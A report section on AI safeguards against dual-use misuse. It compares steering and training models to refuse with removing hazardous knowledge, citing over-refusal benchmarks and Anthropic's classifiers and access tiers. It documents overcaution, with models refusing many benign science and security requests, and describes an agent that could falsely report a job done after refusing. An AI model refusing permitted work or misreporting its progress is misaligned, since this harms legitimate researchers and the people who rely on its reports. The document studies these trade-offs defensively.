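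### Strengthening refusal by steering

Developers can also try to strengthen refusal without retraining, by amplifying a feature associated with refusal. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tested this on Phi-3 Mini, a small open model, in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They recorded which SAE features were active while the model refused a single request about making a petrol bomb, then clamped candidate features to high values to see which increased refusals. They compared the best feature with a system prompt, a standing instruction that told the model to consider safety before answering. They measured refusal rates on WildGuard, a set of prompts that includes adversarially worded ones.

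| Version | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | General subjects (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% |
| Feature clamped at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% |
| Feature clamped at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% |

The strongest setting made the model refuse nearly all the unsafe prompts, but also over two-thirds of the safe ones. It removed three-quarters of the model's above-chance accuracy on MMLU. Refusals can't explain that drop, because the team found none in the MMLU answers. The steered model was much more likely to choose option C than any other. A similar experiment on Llama-3.1-8B also increased refusals of both unsafe and safe prompts and reduced accuracy.

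Amplifying the refusal feature reduced exam scores, which could mean that refusal shares representations with general knowledge, as the paper's abstract suggests. But the researchers also amplified a feature for Western philosophy, which could reduce scores even more. The large push to the activations is a more likely cause, and it would also explain some of the damage in the early experiments that used clamping to remove biology knowledge. The study is therefore stronger evidence against crude steering than for the claim that refusal and knowledge are inseparable.

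Later work suggests it may be possible to choose features with milder side effects. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered 300 features in each of four models, the largest being Llama-3.1-8B. Statistics available before steering, such as how close a feature's direction is to those of other features, partly predicted how consistent its effects would be and how much it would disturb other features. The best predictors differed between models. Choosing features by their predicted side effects reduced the disturbance in Llama but didn't make the effects more consistent. Duan studied features in general, used a gentler intervention than clamping, and did not test refusal or exam scores, so it remains unclear whether choosing features this way would have made the earlier method work.

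### Refusing legitimate science and security questions

A general test of whether a model refuses harmless requests can miss refusals on topics close to a hazard, just as a general exam can miss a collapse in its virology knowledge. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests for this problem with 2,400 hazardous questions and 600 benign ones across 12 disciplines, from biology and chemistry to law. Each benign question keeps the alarming vocabulary of a hazardous one but changes the purpose to defence, detection or emergency response.

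The table shows six of the tested models. The last column is the average harm score of each model's answers to hazardous questions. The score, which has a maximum of 5, combines how dangerous the question is, how usable the answer is and how much the answer adds to public information.

| Model | Benign questions refused | Hazardous questions refused | Harm when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.8% | 61.2% | 2.45 |
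| o3 | 16.8% | 82.2% | 3.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.8% | 58.0% | 2.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 26.0% | 18.8% | 1.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | 59.6% | 1.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.8% | 54.5% | 1.98 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused a larger share of benign questions than of hazardous ones. Many hazardous questions may sound like ordinary technical problems, while the benign ones contain words that models learn to avoid. But o3 refused over four-fifths of the hazardous questions and only a sixth of the benign ones, so shared vocabulary doesn't make failure inevitable. An earlier comparison of 32 models, which Pattison and colleagues cite, found a rank correlation of 0.89 between safety and over-refusal. The *SciHazard* results suggest a weaker trade-off, at least for these questions.

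GPT-5.4 refused few hazardous questions, but its answers were the least harmful of any ordinary chat model in the study. A model can apparently reduce danger by leaving out usable details instead of refusing. The harm scores are not perfectly comparable, because each model's average covers only the questions it answered. The benign refusal rates combine all 12 disciplines, so they don't show how often these models refuse benign virology questions.

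For security, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 real prompts from a competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The three models tested, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the prompts, counting vague answers as refusals. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening (making a system harder to attack) and 34.3% for malware analysis, but zero for reading logs.

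Models refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the others. The overall rate implies that only about 5% of the prompts contained such words, so nearly nine in ten refusals must have come from prompts without them. A list of forbidden words therefore can't account for most of the refusals. Consistent with this, a classifier in the same paper could predict refusals well from a numerical summary of a prompt's meaning, with a score of 0.83 where 0.5 is chance, but hardly at all from the listed words and claims of authorisation, which scored 0.57.

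Models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students said they were defenders or had permission, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Rewriting the same prompts without these statements lowered the rate to 13.7%, so the difference wasn't just due to harder tasks. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate such claims with jailbreak attempts. An attacker can type the same sentence as a defender, so a claim of authorisation is only useful if someone checks it.

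More refusal training can add to these errors, as it did in the ConceptGuard experiment. Removing the ability to give harmful answers can also cause them. Pruning that ability made Llama refuse most harmless questions about finance.

### What developers do now

Anthropic used several of these approaches in 2026, beginning with an attempt to weaken hacking ability directly. Its April announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 says that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, but doesn't explain the method. Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, compared with 73.8% for its predecessor, although it was better at programming overall. The effort may have prevented gains in hacking that better programming would otherwise have brought, but confirming this would require a version trained without it.

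Anthropic avoided training Claude Opus 5, which followed in July, on cyber tasks. Its *System Card* (2026) attributes the model's remaining skill to general gains in capability. Quartz (2026) reported that Opus 5 found vulnerabilities in 79.4% of one set of tests, almost level with the 80% of Claude Mythos 5, a more powerful model with restricted access. But it turned vulnerabilities into working exploits in only four challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. Finding flaws and exploiting them may be partly separable skills, or exploitation may be harder and the more powerful model better at hard tasks. In either case, Opus 5 acquired a dual-use skill without targeted training.

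Anthropic relies more on classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and responses. In June it released one model in two forms, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity (Anthropic, 2026). When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the system passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8, and tells the user (The Hacker News, 2026). The cyber classifier covers offensive work in general, including reconnaissance and finding flaws as well as writing exploits. A false alarm does less harm when the system passes the request to a weaker model than when it refuses, but a researcher who needs the stronger model still can't use it for that request. Some risk also remains because Opus 4.8 has considerable dual-use ability, as CyberScoop pointed out.

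Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5's safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal" and sometimes caught benign requests. The company said they redirected fewer than 5% of sessions, according to a CSO article republished on longform.social. It expected about 85% fewer interventions on Opus 5 than on Fable 5, SecurityWeek reports. These figures measure how often the classifiers intervene, not their false-positive rates. Even if the overall rate is low, the small share of users who work in security or biology could be interrupted often.

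Part of the reduction came from changing which tasks are blocked. Opus 5 lets anyone search for vulnerabilities in source code but blocks the same search in compiled programs. Anthropic reasons that attackers more often work with compiled programs, whereas defenders usually have the source code. The rule is based on the task, which a classifier can detect, rather than the user's intention. It will still lead to mistakes, since attackers can read open-source code and defenders have to analyse compiled malware. Fable 5.1, a later model, has the same allowance but a wider safety margin because of its greater cyber ability, and Anthropic expects its classifiers to keep blocking some benign uses.

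Security professionals who need more can apply for vetted access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026, has three tiers: Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Applicants verify their identity, describe their work and commit to security controls. Individuals can get only the first tier, and Anthropic works with the US government to review organisations for the third. Without approval, users can review code and patch known flaws, but classifiers may interrupt malware analysis or exploit testing. Anthropic expects to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake, and warns that approved users may still run into blocks on legitimate work.

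Vetting users provides evidence of intent that a prompt can't, but it favours people with institutions behind them. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may need the same help as a large security company but find it harder to get.

In biology, Anthropic applies real-time classifiers to Opus 5 and controls who is exempt from them. It treats the model as able to give significant help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, though it says it can't be sure of this. The document describing these measures mentions filtering the training data only as part of general cleaning, which isn't evidence that Anthropic removed hazardous biology from this model. OpenAI's statement about filtering biosecurity knowledge was more specific and concerned a model whose weights the company released.

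### Open weights and hosted models

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the developer's classifiers and can retrain it to stop refusing. The developer can't see the requests, check who is sending them or withdraw access. Safety then depends mostly on what the weights contain, which favours removing hazardous knowledge over training the model to refuse. It particularly favours filtering the training data, because filtered models have proved much slower to relearn hazardous material than models with safeguards added later.

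In *SciHazard*, closed models refused 58.2% of hazardous questions on average and open models refused 44.0%, but when they answered, their harm scores were similar, at 2.49 and 2.63. Li and colleagues therefore attribute most of the difference in overall harm to refusal, which is the protection that someone with the weights can most easily remove.

A company that hosts its model can exempt a vetted laboratory from refusals, watch for misuse across many conversations and change its rules after release. If a classifier blocks too many virologists, the company can adjust it in days, whereas restoring knowledge to a filtered model requires further training. Refusal and access rules are therefore more attractive for hosted models, especially where overlap is high. They depend on keeping the weights secret, which is why Anthropic lists protection against theft among its biological safeguards. A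 developer could also host the complete model from an SGTM training run and release the version with the hazardous knowledge removed.

### The best reply on each side

Supporters of removal can reply that even a hosted model is only as safe as its refusals. In *SciHazard*, o3 had the highest refusal rate but gave some of the most harmful answers when it did respond. Models also refused less often when researchers built them into agents that search and plan. DeepSeek-R1, an open model, refused 53.7% of hazardous questions on its own but only 12.1% inside a research agent called WebThinker. A model without the hazardous knowledge would reveal less when refusals failed, whatever the cause.

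Answers from Google's Gemini Deep Research agent averaged a harm score of 3.01, compared with 2.33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent's searches supplied hazardous information that the model lacked. If so, a search could also return some of the information a developer had removed from a model, and filtered models can still use such information once they have it. Removal offers the most protection when the missing facts are hard to find or combine, and the least when the danger comes from general skill, as in the attack on HAWK.

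Supporters of refusal can also argue that its mistakes are easier to notice. A researcher who is refused can rephrase the request, apply for access or use another tool. If removal has damaged a model's expertise, the model may give a fluent wrong answer that the researcher has no reason to doubt. This advantage of refusal shrinks when agents work unsupervised. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent that refuses partway through an automated response to an attack could leave a system exposed while reporting that the job is done.

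Campbell and colleagues also object that refusal burdens defenders more than attackers, who can switch to a model that doesn't refuse. But removal has the same problem, since attackers can switch to a model that still has the knowledge. Either safeguard is more useful when the protected model is much more capable than the unprotected alternatives. Refusal can then be selective, giving vetted defenders an ability that attackers can't get elsewhere, whereas removing the knowledge from the only model that has it denies that ability to both.
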